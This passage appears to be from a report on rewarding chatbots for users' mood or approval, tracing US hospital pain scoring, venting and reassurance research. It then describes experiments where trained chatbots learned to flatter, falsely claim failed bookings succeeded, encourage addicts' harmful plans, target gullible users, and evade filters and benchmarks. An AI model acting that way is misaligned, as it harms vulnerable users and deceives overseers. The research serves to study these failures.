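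A user who is treated worse after showing distress may not go quiet. She could get angry, repeat herself more loudly or switch to another chatbot, and any of these would make her learn less to hide her distress or make the learning easier to see in the data. People also hide less when they expect honesty to help them, which is why so many clients eventually tell their therapists the truth. How much masking a reward produces therefore depends on what users think will happen after they say how they feel, and a developer cannot infer that from the messages users decide to send.

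## What happened when hospitals were scored on pain

Users who expect a bad response to their distress learn to hide it. By contrast, from the late 1990s staff at American hospitals pressed patients to say how much pain they were in. From 2012, Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers people over 65, based part of its payments to hospitals on how well patients said staff had controlled their pain. This is probably the largest attempt yet to pay institutions for the relief that people report.

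### From neglected pain to the "fifth vital sign"

In the early 1990s American doctors often left pain from surgery and cancer untreated, and nobody had to record it on the chart with temperature, pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure. In 1996 James Campbell, a former president of the American Pain Society, introduced the idea of pain as a fifth vital sign. As *Pain as the fifth vital sign* describes it, staff should assess pain as regularly as the other four, accept what the patient reports and act on it. ACP Hospitalist (2014) quotes the society's argument that pain assessed with the same zeal as the other vital signs would have "a much better chance of being treated properly."

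The Veterans Health Administration took up the idea in 1999 and required a pain rating from 0 to 10 at every clinical encounter. In 2001 the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most American hospitals, introduced standards for assessing and managing pain. People still argue about how far the Commission went. In a 2016 statement on The Health Care Blog, it said it had never endorsed pain as a vital sign and had used the phrase only to describe what some organizations were doing. Physician's Weekly's *The Opioid Epidemic* quotes passages saying that reassessing pain with every check of the vital signs is useful in some settings, and describes them as strong recommendations.

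*Measuring Patient Experience and Patient Satisfaction* traces the history of HCAHPS, a national survey that hospitals send to patients after discharge. Hospitals began using it voluntarily in 2006. Medicare later tied payment to taking part, and from 2012 it also rewarded good results. Anson, in *Medicare Drops Pain Questions in Patient Survey*, lists the three questions about pain: whether the patient had needed medicine for it, how often it was well controlled, and how often staff did everything they could to help. None of them covered how the patient was doing a month later. Hospitals got credit only for patients who answered "always".

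### What routine scoring did to care

Recording pain ratings changed little by itself. Mularski and colleagues (2006) compared the records of 300 visits to a veterans' clinic before the rating became compulsory with 300 visits afterwards. None of the seven signs of good care they looked for, such as an examination of the pain, a new painkiller or a plan for follow-up, became reliably more common. Doctors prescribed a new painkiller at 8.7% of visits before the change and 11.0% after it. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, the study could easily have missed a rise of less than about 7 percentage points, so a modest improvement remains possible. But of the 79 patients who rated their pain at 4 or more after the change, 52% received no new treatment, and the doctor's notes did not mention the pain for 22%.

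Some of the numbers were also guesses. Researchers checked outpatient visits where staff were supposed to use the scale and found a numeric score on 98% of the charts, but about half of the patients said staff had asked about their pain in words instead. These staff tended to record too little pain.

At a Florida cancer hospital, nurses followed a protocol that set opioid treatment by the patient's pain rating, with the aim of lowering the rating to a satisfactory level. Vila and colleagues (2005) found that patients' satisfaction with pain control rose from 4.13 to 4.38 out of 5. Cases of over-sedation from opioids rose from 11.0 to 24.5 per 100,000 patient days, an increase of about one case per 7,400 patient days. The study had no comparison hospital, and staff may have become more careful about reporting such cases. Still, it is easy to see how the protocol could cause over-sedation.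 *Acute Pain Management*, a clinical guideline, explains that growing sleepiness is the best early sign that opioids are suppressing a patient's breathing. A protocol based only on pain ratings calls for the same treatment whether a patient who reports a 6 is alert or barely awake.

Those patients probably reported less pain because the drugs had relieved it, not because they were masking it. The harm was in something the rating did not measure.

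Critics of patient satisfaction scores often cite a broader study, *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton et al., 2012), which used national survey data on almost 52,000 adults. After adjustment for health and other differences, the most satisfied quarter had about 9% higher health spending and a 26% higher risk of death over the following years than the least satisfied quarter. Bioethics Today's *Worrying about patient satisfaction only harms the patient* argues more generally that satisfaction scores measure how patients perceive their "hotel stay". The mortality figure is weak support for that argument because Fenton and colleagues studied satisfaction with patients' usual doctors, not with pain control in hospital. Seriously ill people may also see their doctors more and come to like them better, and statistical adjustment may not fully capture how ill they are.

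### Whether the survey drove opioid prescribing

By 2016 many doctors and politicians blamed the survey for part of the opioid epidemic. They reasoned that hospitals lost money when patients said their pain was poorly controlled, and that opioids were a quick way to control it. A hospital doctor quoted in *Clinical perspectives on hospitals’ role in the opioid epidemic* described the attitude as "doesn't matter what dose of pain medication we use". According to Anson, 26 US senators wrote to the health secretary that doctors might feel compelled to prescribe opioids to improve their hospitals' scores.

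The sums at stake were small. *Economic analysis of implementing virtual reality therapy for pain among hospitalized patients* calculated that an average hospital's Medicare payment for 2016 would have risen by $7.31 per patient if the hospital had moved from the worst possible score to the best on both pain control and overall rating. Medicare officials called the effect of the pain questions on payment "negligible" at a briefing transcribed by the Quality Reporting Center (2016).

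Doctors could still face a stronger incentive than their hospitals did. KFF Health News' *Doctors Wrestle With Mixed Messages When Deciding Whether To Prescribe Painkillers* reports that hospitals commonly base part of a doctor's pay on patient ratings. Doctors may also have overestimated the danger of a bad score, as therapy clients overestimate the chance that a frank answer will land them in a locked ward.

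Two studies found that opioid use is sometimes associated with better ratings. In one of them, Jena, Goldman and Karaca-Mandic (2016) examined 623,957 admissions at 2,512 hospitals. They ranked the hospitals by the share of patients who said staff had always managed their pain well. The share of patients who newly started opioids after discharge was 0.89 percentage points higher at a hospital three quarters of the way up this ranking than at one a quarter of the way up, or about 9 more patients per 1,000 admissions. Other differences between hospitals could explain this gap.

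Donaldson, Heyming and colleagues (2021), in *A Multivariable Model of Parent Satisfaction, Pain, and Opioid Administration*, studied 15,895 visits to a children's emergency department. Of the parents whose child received an opioid, 71.6% said staff had definitely done everything they could about the child's discomfort, compared with 65.5% of other parents. But the pattern depended on the child's age and pain. For 17-year-olds given an opioid, the estimated chance that a parent would give the department a top rating was 92% if the pain was severe and 84% if it was mild. Parents seem to have judged whether the drug was appropriate as well as whether it worked.

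Other studies found no link between opioid prescribing and how patients rated their pain care. AJMC's *HCAHPS Pain Scores Not Associated With Opioid Prescribing After Surgery* describes a comparison of 47 Michigan hospitals, which covered 31,481 surgical patients according to NEJM Journal Watch. In the fifth of hospitals whose patients filled the smallest opioid prescriptions, 69.5% of patients said their pain was always well controlled, compared with 69.1% in the fifth with the largest prescriptions. *Impact of opioid-free analgesia on pain severity and patient satisfaction after discharge* followed 4,273 surgical patients in 25 countries. Their median satisfaction with pain treatment was 90 out of 100 whether or not they went home with opioids. Those who did spent more time in severe pain, perhaps because doctors had correctly expected them to need more relief.

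These studies compare different patients or hospitals, but *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy* (Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues, 2021) looks at one New York institution before and after it changed its policy. In October 2018 the institution limited opioid prescriptions after hip arthroscopy, a keyhole surgery, to 20 tablets. The average prescription fell by 56.5%, from the equivalent of about 33 oxycodone tablets to about 15. Satisfaction with pain control barely changed, from 4.78 to 4.76 out of 5.

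Only 25 patients had surgery after the change. Given the spread of their answers, the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of about a quarter of a point to a rise of about a fifth. The result is consistent with a review by Hyland, Brockhaus and colleagues (2021), in *Perioperative Pain Management and Opioid Stewardship*, which reports that 42% to 71% of the opioid pills prescribed after surgery go unused. The new limit may mainly have removed tablets that patients would not have taken. This is a good argument for smaller prescriptions, but it doesn't show how patients would rate a hospital that refused them opioids when they were in severe pain.

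Most of these studies also share a mismatch. They counted drugs that patients took home, whereas Medicare asked about pain during the stay.

A direct test of the payment rule would compare prescribing before and after it began, in hospitals it covered and hospitals it did not. The closest evidence is about patients' ratings. The Commonwealth Fund's *Patient Hospital Experience Improved Modestly* summarizes research by Irene Papanicolas and colleagues, who found no evidence that Medicare's incentives had meaningfully improved patients' experience. If the incentives barely changed the ratings, a large effect on prescribing is less likely, though hospitals could have prescribed more without raising their ratings.

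Timing is a bigger problem for the popular claim. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the rate at which American pharmacies dispensed opioids peaked in 2012, the year Medicare began paying for results, and then declined, so the payment rule cannot have caused the earlier rise. The rule may have slowed the decline, and earlier satisfaction surveys may have influenced some doctors, but the evidence doesn't support treating the rule as a main cause of opioid prescribing.

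### Drug marketing and a letter about addiction

According to a defense of the Joint Commission published by the American College of Surgeons (2019), opioid prescriptions had been rising for at least ten years before the 2001 standards took effect. The standards therefore did not start the rise, though they may have added to it.

Many doctors had come to believe that patients in pain rarely became addicted. This belief often came from a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1980, which reported four cases of addiction among 11,882 hospital patients who had received at least one narcotic. The letter contained no evidence about people who took opioids at home for months. In 2017 Leung and colleagues found 608 later publications that cited it. Most used it as evidence that addiction was rare, and most did not mention that its patients had been in hospital.

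Drug companies spread the same message. Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a long-acting opioid, in 1996 and promoted it heavily for chronic pain. In 2007 an affiliated company pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug as less addictive than other opioids. Alpert and colleagues (2022) estimated the launch's effect by comparing five states with the rest of the country. These states required doctors to write opioid prescriptions on triplicate forms, so Purdue expected weak sales there and marketed the drug less. After the launch, OxyContin distribution was more than 50% lower in these states than elsewhere, and overdose deaths grew more slowly. National pain standards applied in all the states, so they cannot easily explain the difference.

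However, opioid marketing and the pain campaign overlapped. Purdue helped pay for the Joint Commission's educational programs on pain, so a hospital trying to lower its patients' pain ratings was likely to learn about opioids from a company that sold them.

### The reversal and its costs

In June 2016 the American Medical Association resolved to work to remove pain as a fifth vital sign from professional standards. Raymond (2016), in *Pain is not a vital sign*, reports that the association also wanted pain questions removed from surveys that affect payment, because doctors could be punished for not prescribing opioids. The American Hospital Association had made a narrower request that April, urging Medicare to stop counting the questions toward payment while it redesigned them, but to keep asking patients about pain and publishing the results (AHA, 2016).

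In November 2016, Medicare removed the pain questions from the payment formula, starting in fiscal 2018. It said it did so because doctors might feel financial pressure. Pain News Network's *Medicare Pain Questions Being Dropped in 2017* records that Medicare again said there was "no empirical evidence" that the questions affected prescribing.

The survey then changed too. According to the U.S. Pain Foundation, the new questions were about how often staff had talked with patients about their pain and its treatment. A hospital could score well on these without relieving anyone's pain. Even so, Fierce Healthcare's *CMS proposes nixing pain-management questions from HCAHPS in response to opioid epidemic* reports that critics feared the new wording would still encourage prescribing, and that Medicare, out of an "abundance of caution", proposed dropping the questions. They were removed in 2019.

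Joy Lewis, who chaired the scientific affairs bureau of the American Osteopathic Association, warned in Raymond's article that doctors might take the reversal as a message to stop checking for pain. In a survey of more than 1,250 people with pain that Anson describes, nine out of ten wanted hospitals to keep asking about pain care, and over half rated their own hospital pain treatment as poor or very poor. A pain news site and a patients' foundation ran the survey, so its respondents were probably more dissatisfied than most patients. But Hyland and colleagues report that fewer than half of surgical patients say they get adequate relief, even though American doctors prescribe so many opioids.

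People who already took opioids for chronic pain were probably harmed most. In 2016 the CDC advised caution with high doses, and some doctors and insurers treated its advice as a strict limit and cut patients off quickly. Agnoli and colleagues (2021) followed 113,618 patients on stable, fairly high doses. After doctors began reducing the dose, patients had 9.3 overdoses or withdrawal episodes per 100 person-years, compared with 5.5 without a reduction. The rates of mental health crises were 7.6 and 3.3. Doctors may have reduced doses for patients who were already in trouble, which would exaggerate the harm. The cuts had many causes besides the end of the survey questions, including new state laws and fear of prosecution.

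Some institutions tried to improve the measure rather than abandon it. *Cancer pain assessment and management* describes Joint Commission rules for 2018 under which numerical scales alone are inadequate and hospitals should also assess how pain affects what patients can do. Lewis wanted survey questions about what staff had done and whether it helped over time.

### What carries over to AI systems

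The hospital case is a poor example of masking because the more serious failure involved patients who honestly reported real relief, although some patients did hide their pain and some nurses recorded a score without asking for one. The nearest equivalent in a chatbot is reassurance that calms someone at the time but leaves them worse off later. Honest answers given right after the conversation wouldn't reveal that harm, just as honest pain ratings didn't reveal over-sedation. Jena and colleagues found a later sign of trouble in insurance claims. Of the admissions followed by an opioid prescription within a week, 42.5% were also followed by another more than 90 days after discharge. Some of those patients still needed the drug, so even a delayed measure requires interpretation.

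Doctors and training algorithms also respond to incentives differently. A doctor can prescribe more opioids because she believes they raise her ratings, even if they don't. Bloom and colleagues cite a survey in which half of emergency physicians believed that opioids made patients more satisfied. Reward training responds only to actual scores. The doubtful link between opioids and ratings is therefore somewhat reassuring about hospitals, but it doesn't reduce the concern about a chatbot whose soothing replies demonstrably improve its score.

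The incentives also differ in strength. Pain scores affected only a tiny part of a hospital's income, and doctors had professional duties, medical knowledge and the fear of killing a patient to weigh against that incentive. If a developer rewards a model only for lowering expressed distress, nothing else in training offsets the incentive. But reassurance is much weaker than an opioid, and a chatbot's reply can't stop someone's breathing by itself.

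Developers who distrust their distress scores can stop rewarding a chatbot for the score and still record it, as the hospitals asked Medicare to do. If they stop recording distress altogether, they will no longer reward the chatbot for soothing the woman with the $9,000 debt, but they won't notice if it starts to ignore her panic.

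## Whether venting and reassurance relieve distress

The woman with the $9,000 debt might spend half an hour telling a chatbot how furious she is with the collector, or ask it four times whether she will be all right. The evidence that venting would reduce her anger or that reassurance would calm her is weak, although many people expect both to work. Distress at the end of a conversation is also a poor guide to distress a few days later.

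### The catharsis hypothesis

The idea that expressing an emotion gets rid of it is called the catharsis hypothesis. Its modern form comes from the Viennese doctors Josef Breuer and Sigmund Freud, who argued in the 1890s that patients with hysteria had to release the emotion from an old trauma. Breuer's patient Bertha Pappenheim, known as Anna O., named her treatment the "talking cure", and Breuer reported that her symptoms disappeared as she described the events behind them. But the historian Henri Ellenberger later found records showing that she entered a sanatorium about a month after the treatment ended.

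Bushman (2002), in *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?*, describes the "hydraulic model" that grew out of this work, in which anger builds up like fluid in a closed container until the person lets it out a little at a time or explodes. If so, venting should leave people less angry and less aggressive. But in a 1959 experiment, people who hammered nails for ten minutes after an insult were then more hostile to the person who had insulted them than people who had not hammered.

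Venting might seem to work even if it doesn't, for two reasons. Angry people's blood pressure returns to normal faster when they can retaliate against whoever provoked them, according to *Ever at the ready for events that never happen*, though taking their anger out on something else has no such effect. Aggression also often fades with time alone, as *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects* points out, so someone who vents and then calms down may credit the venting.

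### Hitting a punching bag

Bushman tested the hypothesis on 600 students. Each wrote a short essay on abortion and got it back with very low marks and the comment "This is one of the worst essays I have read!" The students thought the comment came from another student, who did not actually exist. A third then hit a punching bag for as long as they liked while thinking about their critic, whose supposed photograph was on a screen. Another third hit the bag while thinking about getting fit. The rest sat quietly for two minutes.

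On an anger scale from 15 to 75, students who had thought about their critic while punching averaged 29.8, those who had thought about fitness 27.3, and those who had sat quietly 26.3. The students then played a reaction-time game in which they could blast the critic with noise through headphones. Those who had thought about the critic chose louder and longer blasts than those who had sat quietly. The differences between these two groups in anger and noise were both about 0.3 standard deviations, which is fairly small, but they were in the opposite direction from what the catharsis hypothesis predicts.

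Bushman compared venting to using gasoline to put out a fire, but his experiment can't show that hitting a punching bag made students angrier, because no group thought about their critic without hitting anything. Students who thought about fitness while punching hit the bag more often than those who thought about their critic, yet they were not reliably angrier than students who sat still. Dwelling on the insult seems a likelier cause of the anger than punching, and people can dwell on an insult just as easily while chatting with an AI system.

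More recent evidence suggests that physical venting is useless rather than harmful. *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) combined 154 research reports covering 10,189 people. Activities that raise physical arousal, such as running or hitting things, had almost no average effect on anger and aggression (−0.02 standard deviations). Jogging increased anger and ball sports reduced it, perhaps because they involve play. Activities that lower arousal, such as relaxation, meditation and yoga, reduced anger and aggression by 0.63 standard deviations.

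The evidence therefore better supports a chatbot that talks an angry user through a breathing exercise than one that urges her to let it all out. But the benefit was smaller, at 0.22, among people whom researchers had just provoked, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. People's own reports showed a reduction of 0.68, while reports from others, such as parents and teachers, showed a reduction of 0.10, which could have been chance. This comparison is uncertain because there were far fewer reports from others, but some participants may have described themselves as calmer than they were.

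### Writing about the worst thing that happened

Someone who describes an upsetting event may also come to understand it differently, which hitting a punching bag is unlikely to achieve. The psychologist James Pennebaker developed a way to study this called expressive writing, in which participants write about a trauma and their deepest thoughts and feelings about it for 15 to 30 minutes, usually on several days. A comparison group writes about something neutral, such as plans for the day. Pennebaker and Sandra Beall published the first experiment in 1986. Students who wrote about both the facts of a trauma and their feelings were in a worse mood afterwards, but they made fewer visits to the health center over the next six months.

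Smyth (1998), in *Written Emotional Expression*, combined 13 randomized experiments and found the same pattern. Distress rose by 0.84 standard deviations during writing. At least a month later, the people who had written about a trauma did 0.47 standard deviations better than the comparison group across all outcomes, including physical health, and 0.66 better on psychological well-being.

Later estimates are much smaller. Simply Psychology's *Expressive Writing for Anxiety, Depression, & Stress* summarizes a 2023 meta-analysis of 31 trials with 4,012 people, which found that expressive writing reduced depression, anxiety and stress by 0.12 standard deviations, meaning the average writer does better than about 55% of the comparison group. The benefit still appeared only at follow-up, not straight after the writing, and some other meta-analyses have found no psychological benefit. Anxiety,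 which is the closest of these symptoms to what the woman feels about the collector's letter, may respond least. In studies of health workers, *The Use of Expressive Writing in Healthcare Professionals* found more consistent improvements in depression and trauma symptoms than in anxiety.

A reward for low distress at the end of a session would discourage an AI system from suggesting this exercise. Rewarding the system for upsetting people would be no better, because Smyth found that studies with a larger rise in distress did not report larger benefits later.

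Nobody is sure why the writing helps when it does. Smyth reports that people who use more words such as "understand" and "realize" tend to improve more, as do people whose accounts become more coherent from one session to the next. This suggests that understanding matters more than release, but people who are already recovering may find it easier to write a coherent account.

### What the listener does

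Most people talk about their emotions rather than write about them. *Beyond the Myth of Venting* (Nils and Rimé, 2012) reviews research showing that people share between 80% and 95% of their emotional experiences with someone. *Social Sharing of Emotion, Emotional Recovery, and Interpersonal Aspects* (Zech, Rimé and Nils, 2004) notes that they do this even though talking reactivates the emotion. Studies of real-life events have not found that the emotion fades faster when people share an event than when they keep it secret. Yet people who have talked about an upsetting event consistently say that talking did them good.

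The psychologist Bernard Rimé explains this by distinguishing relief from recovery. An event keeps upsetting someone as long as it blocks her goals, contradicts her beliefs about the world, or still means the same thing to her. Merely describing the event changes none of this. A sympathetic listener makes her feel less alone, which she can easily mistake for recovery, but she recovers only when she thinks about the event differently.

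Nils and Rimé tested this with 89 people, who watched a film about child prostitution, cruelty to livestock and Nazi concentration camps. Each then talked about it for five to ten minutes with a close friend, partner or sibling, whom the researchers had secretly instructed. Some listeners expressed sympathy and others stayed emotionally neutral. Half of each group also offered a more hopeful perspective, for example that the footage had helped to change laws and close the livestock markets. Participants rated how upset the film had made them, then watched it again two days later and gave another rating.

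| What the listener offered | Upset after talking (1–10) | Upset two days later (1–10) | How much the talk helped (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy only | 7.55 | 7.15 | 4.47 |
| Sympathy and a new perspective | 6.50 | 6.09 | 4.62 |
| A new perspective only | 5.82 | 5.30 | 4.23 |
| Neither | 6.65 | 7.02 | 3.70 |

Hearing a new perspective reduced upset by about half a standard deviation right after the talk and by slightly more two days later. Sympathy made people feel closer to the listener and less lonely, but it also left them more upset at first. By the second session, these effects were no longer reliable. People who had received sympathy still tended to say the talk had helped more, although this difference could have been due to chance.

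In this experiment, a distress score at the end of the conversation would have identified the listeners whose friends were least upset two days later. A satisfaction rating would have been a worse guide, because people who got only sympathy rated the talk slightly higher than people who got only a new perspective, even though the sympathy group was more upset at both points. A developer therefore can't assume that the two measures will favor the same replies.

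The experiment was small, and the pairs knew each other well and could have kept talking between sessions. The listeners also had good news to offer that was true. A chatbot can do the same for the woman with the debt by explaining that the collector's letter is not a court judgment, but it shouldn't invent a hopeful perspective where there isn't one. An earlier experiment by Stephen Lepore and colleagues supports Rimé's account. People who talked to a listener who challenged their view of a film recovered better than people who didn't talk, while those with a supportive listener did not. But two other experiments found that simply talking about a film made it easier to watch again, so talking may help even when the listener doesn't change someone's mind.

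### Friends who keep going over the problem

Friends can also go over the same problem for weeks without reaching a new understanding. The psychologist Amanda Rose calls this co-rumination. The two people discuss a problem repeatedly and at length, speculate about its causes and consequences, encourage each other to keep talking, and dwell on how bad it feels. In a 2002 survey of 608 American schoolchildren, Rose found that those who co-ruminated more had closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Girls did it more than boys, especially in adolescence.

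Rose, Wendy Carlson and Erika Waller then followed 813 children for six months and published the results in 2007. Among girls, co-rumination predicted closer friendships and more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Among boys, it predicted only closer friendships. Symptoms also predicted later co-rumination in both sexes, so distress may be a cause of co-rumination as well as a result. The children described their own habits and feelings, and the study does not explain why boys seemed unharmed.

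Co-rumination would be a problem for any reward that counts closeness as a success. The EIBench project's formula for each reply gives equal weight to a fall in the simulated user's negative emotion and a rise in the relationship score. Suppose the chatbot asks the woman to imagine what else the collector might do. If her negative emotion rises by 4 points and the relationship score by 8, the reply earns

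½ × (−4 / 100) + ½ × (8 / 100) = 0.02

The reward is positive even though she feels worse. A developer could avoid this by giving closeness less weight, but might then undervalue companionship for lonely people.

### The reassurance loop

When people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder repeatedly seek reassurance, each answer brings quick relief but can prolong the problem. For the woman with the debt, the loop might run as follows:

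1. It occurs to her that the collector could have her arrested.
2. The doubt frightens her, so she asks the chatbot whether this can happen.
3. The chatbot says that people don't go to jail for owing money on a credit card, and her fear drops within a minute.
4. The quick relief makes her more likely to ask next time. She also never finds out that the fear would have faded without an answer.
5. No answer can rule out everything. She wonders whether she described her case properly, or whether she has missed a court date, and she asks again.

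An experiment on checking suggests why the doubt can grow stronger. Marcel van den Hout and Merel Kindt (2003) had healthy volunteers repeatedly operate and check a virtual gas stove. These volunteers remembered their last check as accurately as others who had checked light bulbs instead, but their memory was less vivid and they trusted it less. Therapists often regard reassurance-seeking as checking through another person, so repeatedly asking for reassurance may also weaken confidence in the answers, though the experiment did not test this.

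The standard psychological treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder is exposure and response prevention. Patients face what they fear and refrain from the rituals that usually calm them, including asking for reassurance. The therapist explains why beforehand, then declines to reassure them, so that they can learn to tolerate the doubt and see that the fear fades anyway. Relatives can learn to respond with sympathy instead, for example by saying that the worry sounds hard to bear. In a 2005 trial by Edna Foa and colleagues, 62% of patients who began this treatment responded to it, compared with 8% of those who took a placebo. The trial tested the whole treatment, so it didn't isolate the effect of withholding reassurance.

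None of this is a reason to refuse to answer the first time. The woman may not know that she can't go to jail for credit card debt, in which case telling her corrects the false belief causing her distress. By the sixth time she asks, she already knows the answer and is asking only for relief.

### A listener who is always available

A chatbot won't lose patience with someone who asks the same question every night, as a friend probably would. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, analyzed Reddit discussions and found that people value chatbots for emotional support because they are always available, don't judge and don't feel burdened. The discussions also included worries about dependency and about chatbots that validate delusions. Reddit posters may not be typical users, and their posts can't show whether constant availability makes anyone seek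 more reassurance. But the qualities they value would also make it easier to seek reassurance repeatedly.

A reward based on how much distress falls during each conversation could favor such a loop. Suppose the woman returns on five nights, and her distress starts at 6 out of 10 on Monday and half a point higher each night after that. Each time, the chatbot reassures her until her distress drops to 3. The rewards are 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, so the chatbot appears to improve all week while she arrives more distressed every night. If the chatbot had ended the worry for good on Monday, it would have earned 3 points once. Any reward that measures only the drop within a conversation has this weakness. A developer could detect the problem by comparing her distress at the start of each conversation.

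Some people want a chatbot to help them talk to others. Liu and Ishfaq (2026), in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, interviewed 17 young American adults with mild or moderate symptoms of anxiety and depression. Several described using a chatbot to sort out their thoughts or rehearse a hard conversation. One had asked it how to word things without provoking the other person, and how to end the conversation if necessary. The researchers' scenarios steered participants toward such uses, so the interviews don't show how common they are. Rehearsing might also leave someone more nervous that evening than a soothing chat would, even if the real conversation later goes well.

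### Comfort for its own sake

Relief can be valuable even if it doesn't last. In Nils and Rimé's experiment, people who received sympathy scored 30.6 on a loneliness scale from 20 to 100, compared with 35.1 for those whose listeners stayed neutral. The difference was no longer reliable two days later, but someone who is alone and frightened at one in the morning may reasonably want company even if it helps only for that hour.

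Comfort may also prepare someone for a new perspective. People tend to cling to their first view of an upsetting experience just after it happens, and Nils and Rimé suggest that it may be best to offer sympathy first and try to change their thinking later. Their experiment did not test this order, because listeners who offered both did so in the same short conversation.

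## What AI systems learn when rewarded for users' approval or mood

A friend can judge when someone needs sympathy and when she is ready for a new perspective, but reward training favors whichever response raises the score. Researchers and companies have trained language models on users' approval, simulated moods and ratings of empathy. Some of these models learned to flatter users, give false good news or repeat kind phrases that offered little help.

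### Training on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment on what approval teaches a chatbot. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose developer had already trained it to avoid harmful replies. They repeated these steps until the ratings stopped rising:

1. The chatbot replies to many simulated users, each with an invented problem or request.
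2. A second language model takes the user's point of view and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treat the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as if the user had pressed thumbs up, and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. Out of 160 conversations, that gives ten of each.
4. An algorithm makes replies like those in the top group more probable and replies like those in the bottom group less probable.

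One of the four training settings was "therapy talk", in which users described a problem such as drinking, gambling or overspending, said they wanted to carry on, and gave high ratings to replies that supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage them. After training, it told one user with a gambling problem that her plan to steal from her workplace was clever.

In the "action advice" simulation, users were unsure whether to try something risky. By design, those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and far more users went ahead.

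In "booking assistance", the chatbot tried to book a ticket, table or room with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the error and tended to give low ratings if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had gone wrong, or to raise doubts about the trip so the user might drop the idea.

In "political questions", the chatbot learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme. This is sycophancy, which means pleasing people with agreement or praise that the facts do not justify.

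Falsely confirming a booking is like telling the woman with the $9,000 debt that everything will be all right. The user really feels better until he arrives at the airport. Talking him out of the trip is closer to masking, because he stops asking for the booking that would have upset him if it failed. A chatbot could similarly learn to steer the woman away from the subject of the collector's letter, so that she mentions it less but is just as frightened by it.

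Before training, the model almost always behaved well, except in some of its action advice. The algorithm could learn only from random variation in the replies, yet harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. This gives less reason to hope that a chatbot that starts out attentive will rarely produce bad replies that score well.

### Singling out vulnerable users

Most people with a drinking problem would probably not reward a chatbot for telling them to keep drinking. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy-talk users into two groups. "Gameable" users, whose backgrounds suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. The other users seemed independent and rated sound advice higher. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in them and to give everyone else appropriate advice.

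Invented ratings show why so small a minority can matter. Suppose gameable users give encouragement a 9 and honest advice a 5, while other users give encouragement a 2 and honest advice a 7. If the chatbot can't tell the groups apart and a share p of users is gameable, encouraging everyone raises the average rating only if

4p > 5(1 − p)

which requires p to be above 56%. If the chatbot can tell them apart, encouraging only the gameable users gains 4 points for each of them and loses nothing with the rest. That holds at any value of p, although a rarer group gives the algorithm fewer examples to learn from.

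The chatbot learned to behave harmfully toward gameable users even when their backgrounds did not suggest that they were gullible. In one variation, the backgrounds differed only in the user's favorite color, red for gameable users and blue for the others, and the chatbot learned the harmful behavior faster than when the backgrounds implied gullibility. In another variation, the backgrounds were identical, so the chatbot could distinguish users only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

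Users also differ in how readily they hide distress. Someone who apologizes for bothering the chatbot may go quiet after a cool reply, while someone else gets angry and lowers the score. If the chatbot can tell these users apart, training could make cool replies common only for those who tolerate them. A developer who looked at average results across all users might miss this.

Ordinary safety tests also missed the problem. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language. When only 2% of the therapy-talk users had been gameable, there was no difference.

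### Safeguards that backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety examples into the training data, in some runs as much as 75% of it. This barely reduced the harmful behavior in therapy conversations, but it improved the models' benchmark scores. A developer who relied on those scores would have thought the chatbot had become safer.

The researchers also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped. In the booking setting, however, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, and the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was worse at recognizing. In therapy talk, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behavior from borderline conversations it passed.

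Reading a model's reasoning may not expose the problem either. When the researchers had a model trained on therapy-style conversations write out its reasoning before replying, the text almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This written reasoning may not reflect how the model produces its replies, but a developer who searched it for hostile intentions would mostly have found expressions of concern.

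### Whether real people are harder to game

These results are open to three objections. A language model playing a gullible person may be much easier to please than a real one, especially when its instructions make it reward bad advice. Most of the experiments used a small model. A company would also have better safeguards than one simple filter.

Williams and colleagues concede that parts of their settings are unrealistic and that they did not measure how often such harm would occur in practice. But they argue that a few users with exploitable preferences are enough for it to occur, and that even a sensible user can't give a lower rating for a booking error he can't see. They also cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human approval misled real evaluators about whether answers were correct. They found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest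 of which has 27 billion parameters, compared with Llama's 8 billion.

Meta has tested the idea on real users with a larger model. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used the heart emojis that people attach to its chatbot's replies to train a model that predicts whether a reply will get a heart. Those predictions, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, were used to train a 70-billion-parameter chatbot. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a chatbot trained with a moderate weight on hearts received them 9.7% more often than one trained with no such weight. A heavier weight raised the increase to 28%.

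The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. When the team weighted the heart reward too heavily, the chatbot also began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart when they end a conversation happily, so the predictor had probably learned to predict hearts for farewells. Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both versions. Helpfulness fell only slightly with the moderate weight, which suggests that approval can be a tolerable part of a reward if other goals count for much more.

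Across ten earlier chatbots not trained on its predictions, the predictor's average score had correlated at 0.95 with how often users left hearts. But users leave hearts on only about 0.1% of messages, so hearts provide little information about most conversations. If the chatbot with no weight on hearts received them at that rate, a 28% rise would mean 1.28 hearts per 1,000 messages instead of 1. A woman panicking about a debt is unlikely to leave a heart whether or not the chatbot has helped her.

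### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

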